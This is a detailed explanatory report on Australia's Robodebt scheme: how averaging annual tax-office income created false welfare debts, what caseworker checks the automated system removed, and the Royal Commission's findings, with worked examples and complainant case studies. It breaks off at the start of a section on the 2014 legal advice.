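# Australia's Robodebt scheme and the removal of human review from welfare debt decisions

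## What was Robodebt, and how does Australian income support work?

Robodebt is the common name for a program through which the Australian government raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) took the yearly income a person's employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. If the averaged figure was higher and the person did not show it was wrong, DHS demanded money back, mostly without a check by a caseworker. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.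 In 2020 it reduced the existing debts to zero and began refunding what people had paid. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Income support, fortnight by fortnight

Income support is regular payments from the federal government to people who cannot earn enough to live on. Some people need it for a few months while they study or look for work, and others need it for years because of age, disability or disadvantage. JobSeeker Payment goes to people looking for work, and Austudy to students. Separate payments go to carers, parents with young children, people with disability and people of pension age.

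Recipients may work, and many do, often in casual jobs. Their payment shrinks as their earnings rise. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payment system, requires JobSeeker Payment recipients to report every fortnight what they and their partners earned, even if they earned nothing. It then applies an income test to that fortnight's earnings.

Services Australia's *How your income changes your payment* sets out the current income test for a single person without the main care of a child. The first A$150 of income in a fortnight does not affect the payment. Each dollar between A$150 and A$256 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$256 reduces it by 60 cents. Someone who earns A$400 in a fortnight therefore loses A$53 on the lower band and A$86.40 on the upper one, a total of A$139.40. Above a cut-off point, the payment falls to zero. A person can receive A$0 for up to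 12 fortnights in a row before Services Australia suspends or cancels the payment, so someone whose work ends after a month or two does not have to make a new claim.

The amount a person can receive therefore depends on when they earned income as well as how much they earned over the year. The Royal Commission linked this to the payments' purpose of helping people when they are in need, so someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight should get help in that fortnight. Uneven earnings are common among recipients. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours, and that for students the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

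During the Robodebt years, the fortnightly declaration was harder to get right than it is now. Until 7 December 2020, recipients had to work out their earnings from the hours they had worked in the reporting period, even if their employer had not yet paid them. An honest declaration could therefore differ from the payslip that arrived a week later. Since that date, recipients have reported the gross amount their employer paid them. The National Aboriginal Community Controlled Health Organisation (NACCHO) described the change in *Simplifying Income Reporting* (2020).

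An overpayment is the amount a person was paid for a fortnight beyond what they were entitled to. If the person in the example above earns A$400 and reports nothing, the overpayment is A$139.40, and the government can recover it as a debt. Overpayments can happen without dishonesty, since people forget shifts and misread rosters. According to evidence before the Royal Commission, actual fraud in the welfare system was tiny. If people were still receiving benefits, DHS recovered debts by deducting money from their payments. Former recipients had to enter a repayment arrangement. If they did not respond, DHS could use debt collectors, and it could also take their tax refunds.

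### The agencies involved

Centrelink is the government service that assesses claims and pays income support. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Centrelink at the time, and DHS staff designed and operated Robodebt. DHS later became Services Australia. The Department of Social Services (DSS) is responsible for social security policy and law, so its minister, rather than the minister for DHS, took the proposal to Cabinet's budget committee. Employers report each employee's pay to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which uses the figures to collect tax. These figures are called PAYG data, after the "Pay-As-You-Go" system of withholding tax from wages.

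Outside those departments, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can also investigate on its own initiative, as it did with Robodebt in 2017. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) could re-examine an individual government decision, including a decision that someone owed a debt, and substitute its own. The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the AAT in 2024.

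Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from two later inquiries. The first was a Royal Commission, a temporary, independent body with the power to compel documents and testimony. Led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, it heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a permanent agency that investigates corruption in the federal public sector. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) is narrower than the Royal Commission's report. It covers the conduct of those six people at particular points in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the scheme as a whole.

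### Data matching

Data matching means comparing two agencies' records about the same people to find where they disagree. The *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* came into force on 23 January 1991, and Australian agencies have matched welfare and tax records under it since that year. A comparison of Centrelink's income records with ATO data began as a pilot in 2001 and ran in full from 2004, so agencies were already matching data when DHS staff drew up Robodebt.

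DHS sent the ATO data about recipients, and the ATO matched it to its own records and returned the matched records to DHS, as described in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. For the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13, the comparison identified 866,857 possible overpayments.

The Australian Taxation Office's income figure covered a financial year or whatever period of employment the employer had entered, while Centrelink's records were fortnightly. Employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. A mismatch was a reason to ask what happened, but the Royal Commission stressed that it did not necessarily indicate an overpayment. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services used mismatches to choose files for staff to investigate. Under Robodebt, the tax office figure could itself become the basis of a debt unless the recipient supplied better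 information.

The Royal Commission also had doubts about the data exchange. Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte whom the Commission engaged to examine the matching process, reported that it lacked proper governance, controls and risk management. The ATO argued that general exceptions in tax law allowed it to pass the matched records to DHS. The Commission saw "a serious question" about whether the disclosure was lawful, IDM reported, but did not decide it. It recommended that the government take legal advice on the exchanges still in operation.

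### Automated decision-making

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, to make all or part of an administrative decision. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government information, applies the term to everything "from simple calculators to machine learning", according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A Senate committee noted in its chapter *Automated decision-making* that the practice is older than AI. One of its examples, taken from the Ombudsman's guidance to agencies, is a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula.

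Robodebt belonged at that simpler end, since it ran on fixed business rules and involved no machine learning. A business rule is an instruction written in advance, such as "if the recipient has not explained the discrepancy, use the averaged figure". A machine-learning system gets its rules from patterns in data, and even its developers may struggle to explain a particular result. The Royal Commission described the Robodebt system as "extremely rigid", in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Once the rules were in the code, they stayed there until people changed them. Officials chose the averaging rule and the software applied it, so explaining the debts does not require looking inside an opaque model.

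The degree of automation varied across the scheme's successive versions, for which Services Australia lists four official names. The first version, in 2015, was a manual process. The best known is the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) of 2016, the automated version in which DHS meant to handle most cases online from start to finish, with as little staff work as possible.

### Timeline

- April 2015: DHS begins a pilot, with staff handling the cases manually.
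- May 2015: The government adopts the scheme in its 2015–16 Budget, within a package that it expects to save A$1.7 billion over five years.
- July 2016: DHS releases OCI to a limited number of recipients.
- September 2016: DHS rolls OCI out in full.
- January 2017: DHS pauses OCI to make changes, after heavy public criticism.
- April 2017: The Ombudsman reports on OCI, which DHS then resumes.
- September 2019: The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advises that aspects of the averaging process do not comply with social security law.
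- 19 November 2019: The government announces that it will no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income.
- 29 May 2020: The government announces that it will refund 470,000 debts in full.
- November 2020: The government settles a class action on terms that include A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.
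- June 2021: The Federal Court approves the settlement.
- May 2022: A Senate committee calls for a Royal Commission in *Accountability and justice* (2022).
- 18 August 2022: A newly elected government establishes the Royal Commission.
- 7 July 2023: The Royal Commission delivers its report, with 57 recommendations.
- 13 November 2023: The Australian Government, which counts 56 recommendations, accepts all of them in full or in principle.
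- 13 November 2024: The Attorney-General's Department opens a two-month public consultation on a legal framework for ADM, which it later summarises in *Automated Decision-Making Reform*.
- March 2026: The National Anti-Corruption Commission finds that two former officials, Mark Withnell of DHS and Serena Wilson of DSS, engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and clears the other four people referred to it.
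- June 2026: A court approves a second class action settlement, for which the government had agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.
- July 2026: The government gives the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework to regulate ADM in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.
- 7 September 2026: Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduces a private bill on the same subject, which is listed in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).
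- 10 December 2026: Start date of a new duty to disclose the use of ADM in privacy policies, as set out in the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

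## How did averaging a year's income create debts that were not owed?

DHS had an employer's total for a person's pay but needed the amount earned in each fortnight, so it spread the total evenly across fortnights. If the person had earned the money in months when they received no welfare payments, the calculation showed an overpayment that had not occurred.

### The calculation

Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, set out the rules of the online system when he was Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. In outline, the calculation had six steps:

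1. Take the total pay that the employer reported to the tax office.
2. Divide it by the number of fortnights in the employment period that the employer gave.
3. Compare each share with the income the person declared for that fortnight.
4. Where the share is higher, work out the payment again as if the person had earned the averaged amount.
5. Add up the differences between what Centrelink paid and the recalculated payments.
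6. Add a penalty of 10 per cent.

DHS divided a person's income by the number of fortnights in the period their employer had stated, which the Royal Commission noted was often the entire financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission gives a simpler account, in which DHS divided by all the fortnights in the year.

DHS used the average when a recipient did not respond by the deadline, when the response left some of the income unexplained, or when the person's figures fell outside set tolerances and remained unverified. It also used the average when a recipient agreed with the tax office's figure. Mr S, a casual security guard who complained to the Ombudsman, confirmed his annual income online because the total was correct, not realising that DHS would spread it across his period of employment. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which DHS cut to zero after he supplied more detail.

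A simplified formula makes the problem easier to see. Let *F* be the full fortnightly payment, *a* the income-free area (the amount a person can earn before the payment falls) and *t* the taper (the cents lost for each further dollar). A person with fortnightly income *y* is entitled to a payment *P*(*y*):

$$P(y)=\begin{cases}F & \text{if } y\le a\\ F-t(y-a) & \text{if } a<y<c\\ 0 & \text{if } y\ge c\end{cases}\qquad\text{where } c=a+\frac{F}{t}$$

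The cut-out *c* is the income at which the payment reaches zero. Now let *T* be the total the employer reported, *n* the number of fortnights in the reported period, and *d* with the subscript *i* the income the person declared in fortnight *i*. The alleged debt *D* is the sum, over every fortnight in which the person received a payment, of what Centrelink paid minus what it would have paid on the averaged income:

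$$D=\sum_i\left[P(d_i)-P\!\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)\right]$$

With the penalty, the demand is 1.1 times *D*.

### A false debt and a true one

Suppose the full payment is A$500 a fortnight, the free area is A$100 and the taper is 50 cents in the dollar, so the payment cuts out at an income of A$1,100 a fortnight. These are round numbers for illustration. The real test has more than one taper, and credits that let people keep more of their payment when they take on work.

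A worker earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims no welfare. Her job then ends. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income, correctly declares none, and receives the full A$500 payment each time, or A$6,500 in all. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year.

Dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$900 above the free area, so on the averaged figure her payment should have been A$50 rather than A$500. The supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The penalty adds A$585, bringing the demand to A$6,435. She owes nothing, yet DHS would be asking for almost everything she received while out of work.

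Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, worked full-time for the first six months of one year and then received Austudy while she studied. She told the Royal Commission it was "really obvious" that DHS had averaged her income over the whole year, The Conversation reported.

Partial evidence would not have cleared the debt of the worker in the example. If a recipient accounted for only some of the income, the system averaged the balance over the rest of the period. Say she finds payslips for six of her 13 working fortnights, covering A$12,000. The remaining A$14,000, spread over the 20 fortnights still unexplained, comes to A$700 each. At that income she is entitled to A$200 a fortnight, and the debt before the penalty is still A$3,900. The fortnights that matter most to her are also the hardest to document, because she did not work in them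 and so has no payslips.

The same method can give the right answer. Suppose someone receives a payment all year and earns A$500 every fortnight but declares only A$300. Centrelink pays him A$400 a fortnight when he is entitled to A$300, so he owes A$100 for each of 26 fortnights, or A$2,600. His employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages to A$500 a fortnight and produces the same A$2,600 debt before the penalty.

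### When the average is correct

The true debt has the same form as the alleged one, with the person's actual income *y* in each fortnight in place of the average. Subtracting the true debt from the alleged debt gives the error:

$$\text{error}=\sum_i\left[P(y_i)-P\!\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)\right]$$

Whether a person declared their income honestly does not affect the size of the error. The error comes entirely from the gap between actual and averaged income in the fortnights on payment. It is certain to be zero if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the job and the employer reported the exact period worked. Some people with uneven earnings will also get a correct result, for instance because their income never rose above the free area, but an annual total is not enough to identify them.

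Averaging is accurate for the man earning a steady A$500 a fortnight, so *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024), a case study of the scheme as an information-systems failure, goes slightly too far in calling it "inherently erroneous". But someone who earned A$1,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 also has an annual income of A$13,000, and dividing by 26 gives A$500 for both people. Better programming could not have recovered the difference, because the annual figure does not show when the money was earned.

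DHS had already warned staff in its guidelines that averaging income over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who worked for part of the year and should have received the full rate of payment at other times. It also warned that the result might be wrong if income "varied greatly".

Employment dates were a common source of error. If the employer in the first example had reported a job lasting 13 fortnights, the woman's averaged income would have been A$2,000 for each fortnight she worked and nothing afterwards, and no debt would have arisen. But employers did not have to give the tax office those dates. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a 2017 Senate committee inquiry, reports that 49.1 per cent of the income records DHS received in 2016 showed employment for the full year. The figure does not separate people who had worked all year from people whose employers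 had not given specific dates.

Ms H, another of the Ombudsman's complainants, left a job in November 2010 when she moved, and then claimed Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment payment at the time. Her former employer's data showed her working there for all of 2010–11. DHS averaged her pay across the year and demanded A$5,874.53, a debt it later reduced to zero. Glenn pointed out that a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break could have a similar problem, because the employer may report a single period from the first day of work to the last.

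Even when the employment dates are correct, averaging can create a false debt if pay varies within the job. Suppose someone on payment all year earns A$300 in 13 fortnights and A$700 in the other 13, and declares every dollar. The average is A$500. Based on that average, Centrelink appears to have paid A$100 too much in each low-income fortnight and A$100 too little in each of the others. If DHS offset the apparent underpayments against the apparent overpayments, the debt is zero. If it counted only the overpayments, the result is a false debt of A$1,300 before the penalty.

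Glenn does not say which of these DHS did. The Royal Commission's summary of the rule mentions only the overpayment found "in any given fortnight", which is consistent with the harsher version but does not prove it. The answer matters for people who worked while on payment, but not for the worker who lost her job halfway through the year. She received no payments in the months she worked, so she has no underpayment to set against the alleged debt.

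Averaging could also work in a recipient's favour. With the same invented rates, suppose a person on payment all year earns A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, earns nothing in the others and declares no income. The true debt is A$650, but the average income is A$100 a fortnight, which equals the free area, so averaging produces no debt. Glenn reported that some people did benefit. When he asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, DHS replied that it had not.

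### Why the law counts fortnights, and how recipients earn

Under the *Social Security Act 1991*, a fortnightly income test determines a daily rate of payment, which Centrelink generally pays in fortnightly instalments. The test counts the income a person earned, derived or received in that fortnight, whereas income tax and family payments depend on annual income. The annual total an employer gave the tax office was therefore suitable for assessing tax, but it was the wrong figure for calculating payments under the fortnightly test.

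A fortnightly income test gets help to people when they need it. DHS spread wages across the year, so money earned in August could count as income in January, when the person had no work. This in effect applied an annual test to people whom Parliament had placed under a fortnightly one. According to the Royal Commission, DHS treated many people as though they had received income when they had not, and as though they had not needed support when they had.

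How often averaging gave the wrong result depended on how much each recipient's earnings varied during the year. Peter Whiteford examined this in his *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*, using Department of Social Services data on people who received payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. The payments he covered accounted for about 91 per cent of the people whose records DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019. He summarised the results in The Conversation.

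Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income across a financial year. The share was below 3 per cent on youth payments, about 5 per cent on Newstart or Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent on parenting payments. Among most of those with variable incomes, more than 90 per cent had periods when their income was over A$100 a fortnight above or below their own average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when the difference was over A$200.

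Many people also moved on or off payments during the year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and over that year some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Most unemployed people and students received payments for only part of the year, so the worker in the first example is more typical than exceptional.

Whiteford's percentages describe recipients in general, so they do not give an error rate for the debts. DHS selected people whose records did not match, and an uneven income does not always produce a false debt. But the selection probably made false debts more likely. DHS compared the earnings a person had declared to Centrelink during a financial year with those on the tax office's records, and scored each case on that gap and on how long the person had been on payment. People do not declare earnings to Centrelink while they are off payment, so someone who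 worked for half the year could show a large gap despite declaring everything correctly.

Social security policy had long encouraged the kind of irregular earnings for which averaging is least accurate, so DHS had reason to expect them. Whiteford found that since 1980 governments had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Recipients who did so could keep more of their payment under the Working Credit, which covered unemployed people and some others, or the more generous Income Bank for students.

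### What happened when DHS used actual earnings

Glenn's case studies include six people whose debts DHS first calculated from tax office data and then reassessed.

| Complainant | Circumstances | First debt (A$) | After reassessment (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | Left her job in November; data showed a full year | 5,874.53 | 0 |
| Ms C | Student with several casual employers | 4,386.09 | 507.55 |
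| Mr S | Casual security guard with changing shifts | 3,777.43 | 0 |
| Ms G | Missed the deadline; later supplied payslips | 2,914.20 | 610.07 |
| Ms D | Casual work for three employers | 2,203.24 | 332.21 |
| Ms B | On payment for six weeks before a full-time job | 1,441.64 | 267.51 |

The first debts add up to A$20,597 and the reassessed ones to A$1,717, or about 8 per cent as much. The people involved had grievances, and Glenn chose their cases to illustrate problems, so they are weak evidence of the typical debt, but they show how far an average could be from the truth. Four of the six still owed something, which shows that a small but real overpayment could turn into a demand several times its size.

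Glenn nonetheless concluded that the system's debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the A$5,850 debt in the first example is also accurate, because the software had only an annual total and divided it correctly. He also rejected the term "error rate" for the roughly 20 per cent of cases in which people explained the mismatch and ended up with no debt. That was reasonable, since those people had only answered a query, but the figure leaves out anyone who received a false debt because they never replied. The Royal Commission, with far more evidence, later found the results frequently inaccurate.

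### The 10 per cent penalty

DHS called the extra 10 per cent a recovery fee. Under section 1228B of the Act, it applied where a debt arose, even in part, because a person refused or failed to give details of their income, or knowingly or recklessly gave incorrect details. It did not apply if the person had a reasonable excuse.

The online system reduced that judgement to one question about whether any "personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. The system applied the penalty automatically if the person answered "no" or did not answer. Recipients had to answer before DHS told them that they had a debt. Someone who rightly believed they had declared everything therefore had good reason to answer "no", and was penalised as a result.

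In the first example the penalty is A$585, although nothing is owed. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had thought about the grounds for charging the penalty. An average above the declared amount does not show that a person withheld or misstated anything, because averaging can create the whole difference, as it does in the worker's case. After the Ombudsman's office raised concerns in early 2017, DHS stopped applying the penalty automatically to people who responded.

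### Faults in the data and software

Some false debts arose because the system counted the same income twice, not because earnings were uneven. To compare declared income with the tax office's figure, the system had to match the employer's name in both records. It could ignore small differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" (the Australian suffix for a private company). But it could treat one job as two if a recipient had written "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, or had given a trading name instead of the company's registered name.

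With the invented rates, someone who earns and declares A$300 every fortnight is correctly paid A$400. If the system counts the A$300 twice, it puts their income at A$600 and their entitlement at A$250. Over a full year, this creates a false debt of A$3,900, even though the person's earnings are steady and their employment dates are accurate. The federal privacy regulator raised the duplication of income with the Senate inquiry, and the Royal Commission later confirmed that it had happened.

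The Commission listed other faults in the version that DHS rolled out in September 2016. The system sometimes deleted details of income that people had already declared, and it treated particular allowances and payments wrongly. Glenn, however, had thought the business rules captured the law accurately and could handle leave pay, termination payments and working credits, provided the recipient entered each type of income correctly for each fortnight. This was hard to do because DHS had not tested the screens with users before the launch, recipients had trouble uploading documents, and the whole platform sometimes went down. If people could not enter their fortnightly figures, the system used the average.

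## Which checks did caseworkers make, and which did the scheme remove?

Before 2015, DHS caseworkers called compliance officers investigated possible overpayments and were responsible for finding out what a person had earned in each fortnight. They could legally require payslips from the recipient and payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS made the recipient, who had no such powers, responsible for providing the fortnightly earnings, and used an average if the recipient did not provide them.

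### The manual investigation

Meers, Durvasula and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, described the old process. They worked for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose investigation of OCI Glenn had reported on three months earlier. Together, the two accounts give six steps:

1. **Select the case.** A year's data matching produced about 300,000 mismatches. DHS ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the strongest, or one in fifteen. It did not have the staff to investigate the rest.
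2. **Read the file.** The officer looked for anything that explained the mismatch. A search of business numbers, for example, could show that two employer names belonged to one company.
3. **Ask the recipient.** If an overpayment still seemed possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other documents. Current recipients who ignored it could lose their payment. Former recipients risked up to 12 months in prison, unless they were unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse.
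4. **Ask the employer.** If the recipient's documents were missing or inadequate, the officer generally used statutory powers to obtain payroll records showing fortnightly pay. If the employer could not help, DHS could turn to other third parties.
5. **Calculate.** The officer entered the fortnightly figures into a debt calculator called Multical and raised a debt if they showed an overpayment.
6. **Consider the penalty.** The officer could add the 10 per cent fee if satisfied that the legal grounds for it existed.

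DHS guidelines allowed officers to average an annual figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual income. Even then, officers were supposed to establish when the person had worked and average only across those periods.

Averaging was older than Robodebt. DHS told the Ombudsman that, since the early 1980s, it had averaged income when it lacked detailed information. According to the Royal Commission, officers had done so in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their real earnings. Glenn does not say how often officers used it, so the guidelines are better evidence of what staff were supposed to do than of what they always did.

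Ms H's case shows how reading the file could reveal an error in a debt calculation. Centrelink had contacted her former employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had stopped working there on 26 November. That information was still on her record when the online system averaged her pay across the year. But a compliance officer who reassessed the case in November 2016 reached the same wrong conclusion. When Ms H later asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. DHS cleared the debt only after a further manual reassessment in January 2017.

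### The five differences

The Royal Commission identified five differences between the manual process and Robodebt:

1. DHS treated PAYG data as the primary source of information about earnings. It could raise a debt on that data even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.
2. Recipients had to disprove the figure. Officers no longer examined the file, spoke to the person and used their powers to obtain employers' records before deciding whether a debt existed.
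3. DHS applied averaging automatically when a recipient did not supply other information that it accepted.
4. DHS intended most cases to run entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible and preferably none.
5. DHS pursued debts from several past years, going back about five years at the start, where it had previously reviewed one year at a time.

The Commission considered the first difference the most important. Once DHS could raise a debt from the unconfirmed annual figure, it could finish a case without any evidence of fortnightly income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the new procedure as inferring that the person had under-reported their income, then inviting them to rebut that inference.

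Meers and colleagues accepted that the method of calculating a debt had not changed. However, the information used in the calculation had. The same formula can produce very different debts from a payroll record and an annual total, so keeping it did not preserve the accuracy of the old process.

The law had always required recipients to tell DHS when their income changed, which is a reason to ask them to account for their earnings. They also entered their own figures in Centrelink's fortnightly reporting and the tax office's online return, but Meers and colleagues pointed out that both dealt with recent income. People using those systems generally knew what records to keep and were still in contact with the agency. OCI could ask about income from six financial years earlier, and many of the people it targeted had long since left Centrelink.

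DHS had also given people poor advice about keeping records. When it launched OCI, its website told them to keep payslips for six months, but the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years. Some former employers had closed or would not help, and the Royal Commission noted that some recipients were reluctant to contact old employers because they would have to reveal that they had received welfare.

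Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so strongest cases from each of the several past years that the scheme revisited, and the Royal Commission thought those cases had probably yielded most of the money owed. The government still expected to find large debts among the mismatches that officers had never examined.

The cases left for OCI were weaker, so a larger share should have turned out not to involve a debt. Yet Glenn found that roughly 20 per cent were cleared after contact with the recipient, about the same share as under the manual process. He said a much higher figure would have worried him. But the figure did not count people who owed nothing and never replied.

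### Averaging by hand in 2015

DHS stopped asking employers for records before it automated the process. Under an interim version that began on 1 July 2015, officers handled 100,000 cases the way the online system later would. They no longer sent legal notices or wrote to employers. Instead, DHS sent recipients a letter asking them to phone the compliance team within 21 days. If someone did not respond or gave incomplete information, an officer calculated the debt by averaging.

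Unlike later recipients, everyone who did respond spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation, tell them what was needed and enter their figures. Glenn thought DHS had failed to recognise how much this mattered when it moved the process online.

The 2015 pilot had already shown that few people would supply their own figures. Only 40 per cent of recipients contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's data, leaving about 20 per cent who might have given DHS better information. The online results were close to what the pilot suggested. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to OCI, according to departmental figures cited by the Royal Commission. DHS had launched the online system in full without properly evaluating either the pilot or the interim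 process.

### From the letter to the debt collector

An OCI case began when DHS sent the person a message about a mismatch, either through myGov, the government's online portal, or by post to their last known address. DHS gave them 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income, and warned that it would otherwise update their record with the figures in the message. If they had not gone online after 14 days, the system sent a reminder. Once the final deadline passed, the software averaged the income, calculated any debt and issued a demand.

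Ms G, who complained to the Ombudsman, missed the first letter. DHS sent it on 29 September 2016 to a myGov account she had set up only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 24 October DHS sent another letter, telling her she had a debt from 2010–11. She said she received the debt notice a few days before giving birth. Her baby was then ill in hospital, and she could not start dealing with the debt for five weeks.

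Ms G emailed DHS on 14 November to ask for an explanation. An officer tried once to contact her but did not reach her. On 2 December, DHS automatically referred the debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to repay it, although Ms G recalled hearing from a collector as early as October. DHS assessed her case manually and reduced the debt only after she provided payslips.

Other people never had a realistic chance to reply. While Ms B was overseas, DHS sent her letters to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. When she returned, Centrelink agreed to give her more time, but a debt collector still contacted her for payment. The Royal Commission regarded such failures as inevitable, because DHS relied on old contact details for people who had no reason to expect a letter.

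People who replied could also receive a debt based on averaged income, as Mr S did when he confirmed his annual total. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She told the Ombudsman that the system only prompted her to confirm her employers and annual totals. She accepted the tax office's figures, so DHS averaged her income.

Ms D then asked online for a reassessment. She said she got a text message at 2 am the next morning saying that the original decision stood. A specialist later used her payslips to recalculate the debt and reduced it. The Royal Commission found that the system did not warn people that confirming their income could lead to an averaged debt. The debt notice did not explain the calculation either.

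Compliance officers still had a role in OCI. The system referred a case to them when it did not accept a person's evidence, and they were supposed to call anyone who said they had not worked for a listed employer. They could fix the problem and return the case to the online system, or assess the evidence manually. But a person who never replied, or who agreed with the annual figure, did not trigger a review. Staff therefore mostly saw cases in which the recipient had managed to challenge the data.

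DHS made an exception for people it classed as vulnerable. Those with certain flags on their records, those in remote areas and those who needed interpreters were to receive a letter asking them to phone for help. But DHS had designed the flags to show who might struggle to meet job-search requirements, so someone who became ill or homeless after leaving welfare might not have one. Ms C, the student in the earlier table, had no flag when her debt went to a collection agency. She later told the government that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts.

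### Why the savings depended on removing staff

The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from reviewing the roughly 867,000 possible overpayments. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review them all. To finish sooner, the government could either pay for a much larger workforce or do far less work on each case.

According to Glenn, DHS gained its main efficiencies by no longer seeking information from employers, sending letters automatically, moving the calculation online and having recipients enter their own data. Meers and colleagues called the decision to average tax office data, instead of obtaining fortnightly records, "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". Without averaging, an officer would have had to intervene whenever a recipient did not provide fortnightly figures.

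Phone calls also took up staff time. The interim letters in 2015 had asked people to call the compliance team, but the first OCI letters did not include its number. Glenn treated this as one of several failures to communicate clearly. The Royal Commission, which had more evidence about the design of the letters, found that DHS employees had deliberately left the number out to force recipients to respond online. They had drawn on "behavioural insights", meaning research into how people respond to different prompts. DHS also told compliance officers to direct people online.

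Many people called Centrelink's general lines instead and faced long waits. Mr R told the Ombudsman that when he asked to see someone in person, staff said he could not have an appointment and would have to use an office computer without help. His record contained an instruction to refer him to his online account if he made contact. DHS had no record of the call, but the Ombudsman was satisfied that it had taken place. A week later, Mr R reached an officer who took his earnings over the phone, and he turned out to owe nothing.

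After the full launch in September 2016, DHS began sending letters to about 20,000 people a week, as many as officers had previously investigated in a year. DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in the 2016–17 financial year, roughly 39 times the previous annual number. Glenn found that DHS had underestimated how many people would need help and had put too few resources into its phone services.

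### What staff did in each version

DHS changed the scheme several times, and official accounts differ slightly on its dates and names. Services Australia counts the early 2015 pilot as the start. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the inquiry and the taskforce set up in response, starts from July 2015. It also calls the third version Employment Income Intervention, while Services Australia calls it Employment Income Confirmation.

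| Version | What staff did | Did averaging remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual intervention, 2015 | Spoke to people who responded, entered their figures and calculated debts, without seeking employers' records | Yes; officers averaged income by hand |
| Online Compliance Intervention, 2016 | Reviewed cases flagged by the system, helped some callers and reassessed debts | Yes; the system averaged income automatically |
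| Employment Income Confirmation, 2017 | Tried to phone people who did not reply, and assessed disputed or complex cases | Yes; it still applied when people did not provide accepted information |
| Check and Update Past Income, 2018 | Services Australia's summary does not describe a separate staff role | Yes, as the sole basis for some debts until November 2019 |

The 2017 version restored some human contact. DHS put the compliance phone number back in its letters on 20 January, two weeks after the Ombudsman's office recommended it. From February, it sent the first letter and first reminder by registered post and gave people 28 days from receipt to respond. It also planned to phone people who had not completed the process after a second reminder, and it sent a case to a compliance officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment or could not find payslips or bank statements.

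These changes made it easier to correct a wrong figure, but the recipient still had to act. If someone did not accept the provisional result within 14 days, DHS could apply the tax office's data and raise a debt. Glenn recommended that DHS use its legal powers to obtain records for people who asked for help and could not reasonably get them themselves. Meers and colleagues reported in July 2017 that DHS had accepted his recommendations and begun to implement them. Even then, DHS would check with an employer only if the recipient asked for help, whereas under the old process the officer was expected to seek the records before averaging anyone's income.

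## Why was the scheme approved, and why did the warnings not stop it?

Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a document that did not mention income averaging and wrongly stated that the plan required no change to the law. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) had already advised that averaging might be inconsistent with social security legislation. Over the next four years, the Ombudsman's staff, several tribunal members and an outside law firm also concluded that averaging lacked a legal basis. The Ombudsman left this conclusion out of his published report, DHS ignored the wider implications of the tribunal decisions, and nobody acted on the law firm's draft advice.

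### The advice of 2014

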